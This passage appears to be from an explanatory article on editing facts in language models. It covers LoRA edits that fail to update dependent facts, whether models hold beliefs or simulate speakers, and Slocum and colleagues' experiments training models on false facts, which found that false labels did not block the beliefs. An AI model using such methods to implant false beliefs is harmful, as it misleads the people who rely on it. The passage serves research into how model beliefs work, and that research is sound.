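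Hase and colleagues edited the model with LoRA and compared its answers with the ideal reasoner's. The table covers only edits that should have changed the answer about a dependent fact. The error is the average difference between the model's probability and the ideal reasoner's.

| Question | Accuracy, before → after | Error, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 90% → 100% | 0.20 → 0.04 |
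| Dependent fact about the same subject | 97% → 1% | 0.34 → 0.59 |
| Same relation, another subject | 91% → 90% | 0.21 → 0.20 |

The edit changed the model's answer to the prompt used to make it and didn't affect other subjects, but the model almost never adjusted the probability of facts that the edit made more or less likely. Similarly, a model edited to say that Tim Cook works at Amazon might still assign the same probability to his living in California.

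After an edit, the model could also give a high probability to a sentence and a low one to the claim that the sentence "is true". This matches the true-or-false results for much larger models. But the small model was already inconsistent in this way before the edit, and the edits made it worse. No editing method can get a model to apply "true" and "not" to a new fact if it never learned what those words mean.

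Real language models may infer these consequences more easily, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model might do better. Still, the experiment tests consequences that are likely but not certain, which most benchmarks leave out. In an example from *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a model that learns that a new planet was discovered in 2025 should also assign a higher probability to astronomy textbooks changing in 2026.

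### Whose belief an edit changes

All of this assumes that the model has beliefs to revise. Hase and colleagues describe two alternatives. A language model learns from text by many authors, so it may simulate different speakers instead of holding beliefs of its own. An edit might then change what one simulated speaker believes but not the others, which would explain why a change of context can bring back the original answer. A model might also be more like a database, which has no aim of being consistent, so people would be responsible for any contradictions in it.

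Both comparisons fit chat models less well, because training that rewards truthful answers pushes these models towards a single, fairly coherent view of the world. Nobody knows how far it pushes them. It also isn't clear that a few training steps on one sentence would cause anything like a rational change of mind, since predicting text from a fixed collection doesn't teach a model to revise what it has learned.

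One result from Slocum and colleagues suggests that the idea of simulated speakers is at least partly right. When they labelled their training documents as false, the model still came to believe all but the egregious facts. They also trained it on conversations with an instruction to pretend that the facts were true. When they removed that instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that this training changed how the model plays a role but not its usual, truthful way of answering.
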